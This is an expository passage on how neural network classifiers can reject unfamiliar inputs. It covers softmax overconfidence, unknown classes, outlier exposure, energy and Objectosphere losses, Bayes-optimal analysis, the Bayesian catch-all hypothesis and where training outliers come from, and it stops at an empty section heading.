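# Learned unknown classes and reject options in neural networks

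## Why classifiers need a way to say "none of these"

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs into species, scans into diagnoses, or customer messages into types of request. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort inputs from labelled examples. The listed categories are the known classes, and an ordinary network has no output for an input that belongs to none of them. A reject option is any rule or output that lets a system decline to answer. One kind is an unknown class, an extra output that developers train the network to give for inputs outside the list.

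### Softmax and forced choice

The last step of nearly every such network is a function called softmax. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each of its K known classes. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the probability of class c is

p(c) = e^(score of c) / (e^(score of 1) + … + e^(score of K)).

The results are positive and sum to 1 by construction, and the program reports the class with the largest.

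Suppose someone scans the letter B into a digit reader. A B looks somewhat like an 8, so "8" scores 3, "3" scores 0, and each of the other eight digits scores −3 (these scores are made up). Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so "8" gets 20.1/(20.1 + 1 + 8 × 0.05), or 93%. A clearly written 8 might instead produce scores of 8, 5 and 2 in the same places. Every score is five points higher, but "8" still gets 93%, because adding a constant to all the scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Softmax keeps the differences between scores but discards their overall level, which in this example was the only sign that the B fits every digit badly.

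In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on inputs that were not digits. The top probability averaged 86% on handwritten characters, 92% on typeface characters and 91% on random noise. They attribute this to the exponential function used to compute the probabilities, which turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) gives a simpler example, in which a linear classifier that has learned only 0 and 6 labels a 9 as a 6. Its boundary divides the whole space of possible images in two, so the 9 must get one of the two labels.

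### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier may decline to answer for two different reasons: the input is ambiguous, or it is novel. A hurried pen stroke that could be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous, since it fits two known classes. The letter B is novel to a digit classifier because it doesn't belong to any class the classifier knows. Chow's rejection rule, the classical treatment of declining to answer, concerns ambiguity.

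Softmax can express ambiguity by putting half the probability on "4" and half on "9", but it has no comparable way to express novelty. A novel input can produce a 50/50 split, like the pen stroke, or 93% for one class, like the B. A low top probability is therefore a fair sign of trouble, but it doesn't show whether the input is ambiguous or novel. A high one means only that one known class beat the others. The distinction matters because a clerk can resolve an ambiguous digit by choosing between the two leading candidates, whereas every candidate is wrong for the B.

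The top probability still carries some information about whether an input is novel. Genuine digits tend to score even higher than 92%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's main result is that this gap is often useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A random digit has a higher top probability than a random typeface character 85% of the time. The figure is 96% against handwritten characters and 90% against noise. A confidence of 92% means little on its own, but ranking inputs by confidence puts most digits ahead of most non-digits.

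### Kinds of input and kinds of shift

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) starts from the observation that a classifier has a finite set of known classes but could be given an unlimited variety of other inputs. Developers can collect only a small part of that variety for training. The examples they collect are training outliers, also called negatives or known unknowns. Inputs unlike both the known classes and the training outliers are novel inputs, or unknown unknowns. In one experiment, the known classes were the ten digits, the training outliers were Latin letters, and the novel inputs were characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A network trained only on the digits gave most of the Devanagari characters a high probability of being some digit.

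Unknown classes vary in how much they resemble the known ones. To a classifier of dog breeds, an unlisted breed is near novelty and a lorry is far novelty. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) write that detection methods usually do well when the unknown classes are far from the known ones and typically fail when the two are similar. They also object to testing on random noise, because it doesn't show how a method handles a real new class. Their own tests use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and vary the similarity between known and unknown classes. In one test, the known classes are all dogs and the unknown classes are far from them in meaning. In the others, the two groups are more similar.

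A new class is also different from covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, a phone photographed in odd light should still be labelled "phone". *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2023) tests a classifier separately on altered pictures of known objects, which it should still name, and on new classes and unrecognisable images, which it should label "unknown".

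Much of the literature uses "out-of-distribution" both for inputs that fit no known label and for inputs that differ in style but still fit one (covariate shift), which can make a result look better than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, then treated reviews of other products as outliers. Film reviews ranked above product reviews 95% of the time. But a product review is also either favourable or unfavourable, so a system that refuses it may be discarding a correct answer. They also tested a program that had learned to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles on text from weblogs, where the same labels still apply. The ranking was right only 61% of the time for weblogs, against 80% for tweets, which they attributed to weblogs being closer in style to newspaper prose. Distance from the training data therefore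 matters for covariate shift too, but detecting a change of style is different from recognising that no label applies.

### AUROC and FPR95

The two main measures in this research both require a score, such as the top softmax probability, that should be higher for familiar inputs than for outliers.

Suppose a classifier scores 20 familiar inputs and 5 outliers. Seventeen of the familiar inputs score above 0.95, and the other three score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The outliers score 0.93, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40.

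AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. The 20 familiar inputs and 5 outliers make 100 pairs. The seventeen high-scoring familiar inputs outscore all five outliers, which accounts for 85 pairs. The input at 0.90 outscores four outliers, the one at 0.80 outscores three, and the one at 0.60 outscores two. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 94 of the 100 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage, as with the 85%, 96% and 90% for the digit reader. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold moves.

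FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar inputs, and lower is better. Here, accepting 19 of the 20 familiar inputs means accepting everything that scores 0.80 or higher. That includes two of the five outliers, at 0.93 and 0.85, so the FPR95 is 40%. The same scores give an AUROC that sounds excellent.

The definition above comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and is still used, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and measure the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected. In the toy count, catching all five outliers means rejecting everything up to 0.93,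 including three of the twenty familiar inputs. This gives an FPR95 of 15% instead of 40% from the same scores. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation. FPR95 figures from different papers are not comparable until one has checked which convention each paper uses. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

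Neither measure depends on how common outliers are, but their frequency can matter a lot in use. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, then out of 10,000 inputs, the toy detector at its 95% threshold rejects 60 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. About nine in ten rejections are therefore false alarms.

In Liang and colleagues' results, error rates varied widely with the type of outlier. They tested their method, ODIN, on a network trained to recognize the 100 object classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset. ODIN slightly alters each image and then rescales the softmax scores. FPR95 was 0.2% on random Gaussian noise. On photographs from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, it was 17.3% for small crops and 44.3% for whole images shrunk to size, even though they had tuned the method on a sample of each kind of outlier. The AUROC for the shrunken photographs was 0.907. They suggest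 that a crop looks less like a CIFAR picture than a shrunken photograph does because it shows only a fragment of a scene.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science know this difficulty from Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian lists the possible hypotheses and gives each a prior probability. When evidence arrives, she multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the total so the results sum to 1. This is the same arithmetic as softmax, with the logarithm of each product as the score, so it also assigns all the probability to the listed hypotheses, even if none of them is true.

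Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector with two hypotheses about a restaurant. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She tests five dishes and all five come up positive. The probability of that result is one in ten billion under the first hypothesis and about 3 in 10,000 under the second. Both hypotheses fit the result very badly, but with equal priors the second ends up with a probability of more than 99.9999% because the first fits even worse. The inspector starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, a possibility that neither hypothesis covers.

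The obvious repair is to add a catch-all item to the list. In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on the Error Statistics site, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed completing any list with "something else". George Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered, "We do not know." The usual philosophical source for the idea is a 1970 essay by Abner Shimony. He offered the catch-all hypothesis, that none of the explanations under consideration is true, as a way to stay open-minded. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that Shimony advised against giving it a numerical prior.

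Reserving prior probability for "something else" is the easier half of the problem. Suppose the inspector reserves 1%. To update, she also needs the probability of five positives given "something else". If that is 1, as it would be with contaminated strips, the probability of a careless kitchen falls to under 2%. If it is 1 in 32, as with five coin flips, the careless kitchen gets about 34%. If it is one in a million, the careless kitchen stays above 99.99%. The evidence and the prior are the same in all three cases, so the conclusion depends entirely on a likelihood that nobody can supply, because "something else" implies no definite probability for the results.

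Wenmackers and Romeijn's own solution leaves both unknown numbers as symbols. The inspector can still say that the careless kitchen is about three million times more probable than the careful one, but not how probable either is. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that their solution also loses the classical guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis, and offers a version that restores a form of that guarantee.

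An unknown class may offer a practical way around Barnard's objection. Nobody can write down what "something else" predicts, but developers can collect examples of it and train a network on them. Those examples cover only part of "something else", which includes every input outside the known classes. The central question is therefore whether an output trained on some of these inputs also responds to the rest, especially to novel inputs that resemble the known classes.

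### From zip codes to open-set recognition

The first neural networks with a reject option were built to read handwriting. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes a reader for digits from real US mail that rejected a small percentage of them as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. According to Dhamija and colleagues, Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, addressed softmax's insensitivity to the overall level of the scores by adding a constant, e^α, to softmax's denominator, and interpreted it as an output for "none of the above".

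With α = 5, the total for the letter B rises from 21.5 to 169.9. The probability of "8" drops from 93% to 12%, and "something else" gets 87%. The genuine 8, whose scores were higher to begin with, is still classified as "8" with 89% probability. In Bayesian terms, "something else" now has a score, which is the same for every input. This rejects the B only because its scores were low, and a letter that scored as high as a real digit would still be accepted as one.

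Bisgin and colleagues trace today's garbage class (another name for the unknown class) to this paper, though training did not adjust the 1990 constant. Bromley and Denker soon used actual junk as training data in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993). The trained version was later widely used in object detectors as a "background" class, because a program that detects cars and pedestrians must reject the many patches of a photograph that contain neither.

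Open-set recognition, the task of naming the known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training, developed largely separately from this engineering practice. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard open-set test, in which a model is trained on some of a dataset's classes and tested on all of them. Novelty detection is the special case with a single known class, and anomaly detection allows for some abnormal examples hidden in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection overlaps heavily with open-set recognition but usually draws its outliers from a different dataset. The survey found that these fields had developed independently and that researchers in each had presented training on outliers as a new idea.

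OpenMax, an influential open-set method from 2016, estimated the probability that an input was "unknown" from how far its features lay from those typical of each known class. Features here are the numbers a network computes just before its output layer. OpenMax used no outliers in training. Dhamija and colleagues noted in 2018 that none of the earlier open-set papers had compared their methods with a background class. Object detectors had used background classes for years, but as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested one on kinds of input missing from its training.

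## How an unknown class is trained and what it estimates

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from their targets. For a labelled example, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(correct class), where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A training outlier belongs to none of the known classes, so developers must decide what the network should output for it.

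### An extra output

The most direct choice is to give outliers their own label. The network gets K + 1 outputs, every training outlier is labeled K + 1, and the loss stays the same. Take the letter B again, which scored 3 for "8", 0 for "3" and −3 for each of the other eight digits. If the new "unknown" output starts at 0, softmax gives "8" a probability of 89% and "unknown" 4%. Cross-entropy pushes each score with a strength equal to the gap between its target and its current probability. The push is therefore 0.96 upward for "unknown" and 0.89 downward for "8", while the scores for the other digits barely move because their probabilities were already close to 0.

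Outliers are cheap to collect and usually outnumber any single known class, which would tilt the network towards "unknown". Bisgin and colleagues correct for this by weighting each example of class c by

w(c) = N / (C × N(c)),

where N is the number of training examples, N(c) the number in class c, and C = K + 1 the number of outputs. With 1,000 examples of each digit and 50,000 outliers, a digit counts 5.45 times and an outlier 0.11 times, so all eleven classes carry the same total weight.

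Dhamija and colleagues point out that training in effect finds a suitable value of Matan and colleagues' constant for each input. *Drainage* (2025) again gives the extra output a fixed score, so that output collects inputs without a high score for any known class. The method needs no outliers for training. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods on plant diseases, gives each output its own yes-or-no loss, so the probabilities need not sum to 1.

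Dhamija and colleagues also object that the extra class forces the features of all outliers into one region, however different the outliers look. For example, a letter that resembles an 8 and a photograph of a lorry must both be mapped to that region.

### A uniform target

Outlier exposure avoids this by adding no output. Hendrycks and colleagues train the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an outlier. The loss on an outlier is cross-entropy with a target of 1/K for every class:

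−(1/K) × [log p(1) + … + log p(K)].

The loss reaches its minimum of log K, or 2.30 for ten digits, only when all ten probabilities are equal. The loss for the B starts at 5.17. Training pushes "8" down with a strength of 0.83 and pushes the eight lowest digits up with almost 0.1 each. The uniform target flattens the differences between the digits rather than drawing probability away from them, as an extra class would have done.

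The full objective is the average loss on known inputs plus λ times the average loss on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues use λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which they chose to keep classification accuracy almost unchanged. They mostly apply this objective to a classifier already trained in the ordinary way, though they report that using it from the start can work better.

The entropic open-set loss of Dhamija and colleagues uses the same formula for outliers. It has no λ, so the balance depends on how many outliers the training set contains.

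*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the uniform target as the usual form of outlier exposure. *AOE* (2026) argues that this target is not the best one. It instead uses a softened copy of the network's own prediction and learns how much to soften it. For instance, dividing the network's scores for the B by 4 gives "8" a target of 31% instead of the uniform 10%.

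### Penalties on feature size and energy

A uniform target constrains only the differences between scores, so ten scores of 8 satisfy it as well as ten scores of 0. Two other losses act on the overall level of the scores, which does not affect the softmax output.

Dhamija and colleagues noticed that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller features even in ordinary networks. Their Objectosphere loss exaggerates the difference. Write ‖F‖ for the length of the feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To the entropic open-set loss they add λ times

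- max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for a known input,
- ‖F‖² for an outlier.

The first term penalises a known input whose features are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and the second pulls an outlier's features towards zero. In a network without bias terms (constants added to the scores), zero features make every score zero and softmax uniform. The entropic loss alone has other minima, because long features can also produce equal scores if they lie at right angles to every class's weights. A small change to such features can make the network confident again. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, with the added penalty, an outlier's loss is at a minimum only when its features are zero.

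Measurements on the digit network suggest that the uniform target accounts for most of the relative separation in feature length between digits and unknown inputs. With ordinary training, features averaged 95 in length for digits and 32 for inputs of kinds absent from training. The entropic loss changed these to 50 and 1.5, and Objectosphere to 77 and 2.2. Objectosphere gives the widest absolute gap, but the ratio between the two lengths is about the same as with the entropic loss.

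Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, work with the scores instead of the features. They define an input's energy as minus the logarithm of softmax's denominator:

E(x) = −log(e^(score of 1) + … + e^(score of K)).

High scores mean low energy. Softmax gives both the B and the clearly written 8 a probability of 93%, but the B has an energy of −3.07 and the 8 has −8.07. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from a real network trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 picture and a photographed house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

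Energy can serve as a score for any finished classifier. Liu and colleagues also train the network to widen the gap, adding to the ordinary loss 0.1 times the average of

- max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over known inputs,
- max(0, m_out − E(x))² over outliers.

The margins m_in and m_out are chosen energies, and m_in is the lower of the two. The paper swaps the candidate values for the two margins, and with the values swapped, the loss can reach zero with no gap between the energies of known and unknown inputs. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, the house number's energy of −7.11 is below m_out, so it incurs a penalty of 4.5. Training then lowers all the image's class scores, each in proportion to its softmax probability, until the energy reaches −5.

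### What the outputs estimate

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) asked what these networks would output if they had unlimited data and enough flexibility to minimise the loss exactly. This output, called the Bayes-optimal solution, shows what each loss trains a network to estimate.

Write p(x|in) for the density of known inputs at x, meaning how thickly they cluster there, and p(x|out) for the density of training outliers. Let p(in) and p(out) be the two groups' shares of the training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input at x is a known one is

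p(in|x) = p(x|in)p(in) / [p(x|in)p(in) + p(x|out)p(out)].

Suppose the same input x appears 1,000 times in training, 990 times as a known input and 10 times as an outlier. The most frequent label among the 990 appears 297 times, or 30%. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the average targets, so a network with an extra "unknown" class should give that label a probability of 297/1,000 and "unknown" 10/1,000. In general, the extra output estimates p(out|x) = 1 − p(in|x), and the output for known class y estimates p(in|x)p(y|x,in), where p(y|x,in) is the probability of class y given that the input is known.

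Under outlier exposure, each of the ten outlier appearances has a target of one tenth for every class. Together they add one to each class's count, so the leading class gets 298/1,000. The general formula is

p(in|x)p(y|x,in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

Energy fine-tuning reaches the same quantity as the extra class by another route. At a given x, the average penalty is p(in|x)(E − m_in)² + (1 − p(in|x))(m_out − E)² for any energy between the margins. Setting the derivative to zero gives

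E = p(in|x) × m_in + (1 − p(in|x)) × m_out,

which is −22.82 for the input above. The classifier loses nothing by meeting this target, because adding a constant to every score changes the energy and leaves softmax alone. The same calculation applied to the Objectosphere penalty by itself gives a feature length of ξ × p(in|x), though in the full loss the features also have to produce the class scores.

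All of these methods therefore depend on p(in|x), and it is easiest to see what determines it by writing it as odds:

p(in|x)/p(out|x) = [p(x|in)/p(x|out)] × [p(in)/p(out)].

The first factor is the ratio of the two densities at x. The second is the ratio of their shares in training, and λ and the class weights can change only this factor. Weighting every class equally gives outliers a share of 1/(K + 1), and λ = 0.5 gives them a share of 1/3. These choices shift the point at which the extra class becomes the top prediction, but they don't change the order in which an ideal extra class ranks inputs, because the second factor is the same for every x.

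### Three scores from two probabilities

A detector still needs one number to compare with a threshold. Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish three:

- s1 = p(in|x), which is 1 minus the probability of the extra class. Ranking by energy after fine-tuning is equivalent.
- s2 = p(in|x) × the largest p(y|x,in), which is the top probability among the known classes in a network with an extra class.
- s3 = p(in|x) × (the largest p(y|x,in) − 1/K) + 1/K, which is the top probability under outlier exposure.

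For ten classes, they compare as follows.

| Input | Probability of being known | Top class, if known | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear known input | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Class unclear | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.297 | 0.298 |
| Typical training outlier | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.108 |
| Possibly an outlier, class clear | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Surely known, two classes close | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

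The second row is the input from the count of 1,000. With a threshold of 0.5, s1 accepts it, while s2 and s3 flag it. Which result is right depends on why the class is unclear. If the input is a hurried pen stroke, s1 correctly treats it as a digit, and s2 and s3 wrongly flag an ambiguous digit as novel. If the input is novel but looks nothing like the training outliers, s1 misses it, and the classifier's uncertainty is the only sign of a problem. The last two rows show that s2 and s3 can also disagree, since they rank the two inputs in opposite orders.

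s1 is the best possible score when test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues find that adding the classifier's confidence helps when the two sources differ greatly, which is the usual concern with novel inputs.

They also give a case in which s3 fails completely. A classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, and the training outliers are poker chips. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side spreads the probability evenly over the countries. Outlier exposure trains the network to give the same prediction for a poker chip. With 20 countries, s3 is 0.05 for both. An extra class separates them easily, since s1 is near 1 for the coin and near 0 for the chip, and s2 is 0.05 for the coin and almost 0 for the chip.

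Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest option in an unknown situation, though the choice mattered little in their experiments. Networks trained in the same way with different losses had similar error rates on average, as expected if the losses estimate the same quantities. However, the derivations describe an ideal limit, and Bitterwolf and colleagues note that a real network may approach it arbitrarily slowly.

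### A one-dimensional example

Even the ideal solution can go badly wrong on a novel input. Suppose that each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). Training outliers follow N(6,1), and the two groups are equally common. The log-odds for "known", meaning the logarithm of p(in|x)/p(out|x), are

−x²/2 + (x − 6)²/2 = 18 − 6x.

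They are zero at x = 3, halfway between the groups. Inputs below 3 count as known and inputs above 3 as unknown, which is correct for 99.9% of each group.

A novel input at x = −8 is eight standard deviations from the centre of the known inputs, on the opposite side from the outliers. Its log-odds of being known are 18 + 48 = 66, so the ideal extra class gives odds of about 5 × 10²⁸ to 1 that it is known. The log-odds are only 18 for an input at 0, the most typical known input. Any threshold on s1 that rejects the novel input therefore also rejects practically all the known ones.

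The density at −8 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for known inputs and 10⁻⁴³ for training outliers, so the network assigns a novel input there to a known class. Outlier exposure would do no better unless the classifier was unsure which known class the input belonged to. Dhamija and colleagues point out that using a background class assumes that a network which recognises its training outliers will also prefer "unknown" for novel inputs. That assumption is false here, even though the network recognises its training outliers almost perfectly.

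Replacing the outliers with a uniform "something else" density of 0.01 between −50 and 50 solves the problem in this example. At −8, that density is two trillion times the density of known inputs, so the new rule rejects the input. It accepts anything between −2.7 and 2.7, which covers all but 0.7% of known inputs, and rejects nearly all of the old training outliers around 6. It would not detect a novel class centred on 1, where known inputs are still common.

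*Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) describes a fault detector of this kind for a 34-metre antenna that NASA used to track spacecraft. A neural network distinguished normal operation from three known faults, and a fifth state covered "all other possible states". To decide between the fifth state and the rest, Smyth fitted a density to the known data and gave the unknown state a flat density over a bounded range. During a test, the system reported an unknown state for part of a two-minute stretch. The sensor records contained large disturbances of unknown origin, which a version without the density model had attributed to one of the known faults.

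Smyth's density model used only two of the twelve available measurements, because such models work poorly with many inputs. Smyth also called the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed". The accepted region depends on the range assumed for such data. In the bell-curve example, widening that range a hundredfold, to between −5,000 and 5,000, extends the accepted region from 2.7 to 4.1 on either side of the mean.

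### Why a flat density fails for images

If p(x|out) is the same everywhere, p(in|x) increases with p(x|in), so ranking inputs by p(in|x) is the same as ranking them by the density of the known data. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build on a 1994 result by Christopher Bishop to prove that this ranking is the best possible if outliers really are uniform.

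Bitterwolf and colleagues apply the equivalence in reverse, treating a detector that thresholds density as a classifier that separates the known data from uniform noise. A CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. Drawing all of them at random produces coloured static, and the chance of getting anything like a photograph is negligible. The classifier therefore only has to tell photographs from static, so it learns almost nothing about telling one kind of photograph from another.

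They trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared it with PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the density of images directly. Both had an AUROC of 1.00 against noise. On photographs of house numbers, the classifier scored 0.71 and the density model 0.07, which means the density model nearly always assigned a higher density to a house number than to a CIFAR-10 picture. On photographs of classrooms, the classifier scored 0.35 and the density model 0.89. Both were close to chance against CIFAR-100.

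In theory the two methods rank inputs identically. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the disagreement to chance, since neither kind of training constrains what a network does with other photographs. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because other density models also fail on house numbers. Järve and colleagues attribute this failure to the fact that such models tend to respond more to an image's low-level statistics than to its content. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) is a recent attempt to fix it.

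A better density model would not solve this problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that even the exact density depends on how the data are represented. In the bell-curve example, one can replace each x with the share of known inputs that fall below it. This loses no information, since x can be recovered exactly, but it spreads the known inputs evenly between 0 and 1. Their density is then 1 everywhere in that range, including at the point that used to be −8, so no density threshold can reject that point while accepting the others.

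Treating the density of novel inputs as flat is therefore a substantive assumption, and it is more reasonable in some coordinates than in others. Järve and colleagues estimated the density of a trained network's features instead of raw pixels, and their results were competitive with leading detection methods.

Training with real outliers avoids the dependence on coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies p(x|in) and p(x|out) by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in their ratio. Hendrycks and colleagues also use outliers to correct density models, by penalising a model unless it gives known images a higher density than outliers by some margin.

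### What the training outliers leave open

The catch-all hypothesis that an input is "something else" has no likelihood of its own. Training outliers supply one by replacing "something else" with a particular collection of examples. The output then measures how much more an input resembles the known data than it resembles that collection.

Where both densities are zero, the formula for p(in|x) becomes 0/0 and has no value. In the bell-curve example both densities are positive everywhere, so an ideal answer exists at −8, but no realistic training set could reveal it. Only one known input in 3.5 million falls below −5, and outliers there are rarer still. Consider one network that computes the log-odds as 18 − 6x and another that computes

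18 − 6x − 30 × max(0, −5 − x).

The two agree at every point above −5, so they would almost certainly have the same loss on 50,000 training examples. At −8, the first gives 66, which corresponds to a probability of nearly 1 that the input is known, while the second gives −24, which corresponds to a probability of nearly 0. Because the training data do not distinguish between the two, the network's design and starting weights determine which one training produces.

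Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest drawing training outliers from a distribution with nonzero density at every possible input, so that p(in|x) is defined everywhere. Uniform noise meets that condition, but training on it fails for photographs because no practical sample of noise contains one. Outliers constrain the network only near the examples used in training.

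## Where the training outliers come from

The choice of training outliers largely determines which novel inputs a network will detect. Developers get these outliers from web scrapes, hand-picked classes, image generators, blends of known examples and live traffic.

### Scraped image collections

The simplest source is a large set of unrelated pictures, all of which the network learns to reject. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2008 collection of 32 × 32 pictures from the web, and for larger photographs a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. With Tiny Images as outliers, a CIFAR-10 network's average AUROC on other kinds of outlier rose from 0.893 to 0.978. The training and test outliers did not need to look alike. For a network that read house numbers, training with these photographs raised the AUROC on emojis from 0.964 to 0.998.

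The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Cutting Tiny Images to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference, whereas a CIFAR-100 network hardly improved when exposed to CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training pictures but only ten classes. For a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 outliers, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) rose from 0.785 with ten outlier classes to 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50. AUPR falls when many of the flagged inputs are false alarms. Using noisy copies of known pictures as outliers didn't help, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

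*Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have since stopped using the full Tiny Images collection because it contains offensive and prejudicial pictures. They use 300K Random Images instead, a cleaned subset that Hendrycks and colleagues prepared. The smaller size probably makes little difference, since 50,000 pictures were already enough.

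Another replacement is TIN-597, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that training on it helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most new classes but not MNIST digits, probably because the digits look so unlike photographs. The paper also warns that a network trained to be unsure about a very wide range of pictures can become worse at naming known objects that look slightly different from usual.

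Scraped pictures have worked less well for larger photographs. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) kept the network design and scoring rule fixed and changed only the outliers, using either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a collection of Flickr photographs. On unseen ImageNet classes that closely resembled the known ones, AUROC was 0.751 without outliers, 0.756 with Places and 0.726 with YFCC15M. Street scenes contain little information about how bird species differ, and on unseen bird species AUROC fell from 0.793 without outliers to 0.738 with Places and 0.703 with YFCC15M.

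For text, a collection of training outliers may not exist. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of translation from a less widely spoken language, where developers have few outliers to work with.

### Outliers close to the known classes

If the outliers come from a different dataset, the network can learn to tell the datasets apart instead of the classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the covariate shift between the datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues saw something similar in text. Their detectors improved after they removed some easy cues by editing the outlier sentences to look more like the known ones.

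One remedy is to pick outlier classes by hand. Bisgin and colleagues chose theirs from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that "hunting dog" sits under "dog". In one of their tests, some hunting dogs were known classes and others were training outliers, so the network had to learn differences between breeds. It then performed well on new pictures of the outlier breeds, but most methods did much worse on classes that had not appeared in training.

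Even training outliers from the same collection as the known classes fail to cover many unknown inputs. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers, and ordinary outlier exposure still had an FPR95 of 69% on the paper's test sets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* calls its unknown class for plant diseases "an upper bound of sorts" because the method assumes that developers already have labelled examples of the outliers they will meet.

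Mining automatically finds useful outliers in a large collection by scoring the collection with the current network, which then trains on the difficult outliers. Most scraped pictures are too easy to teach a network much. In a network with an extra class, an outlier that already gets a probability of 0.999 for "unknown" produces a gradient of magnitude 0.001 on the "unknown" logit. It takes a thousand such outliers to match the gradient from one that the network has completely mistaken for a known class.

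Taking only the hardest outliers is risky, because some may belong to a known class. *ATOM* (2020) analyses a collection that mixes many obvious outliers with some examples from known classes. In its theoretical example, a first pass over the known data roughly locates them, and mining then keeps the outliers in the informative region around them. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers extra weight, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on noise.

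### How few outliers are enough

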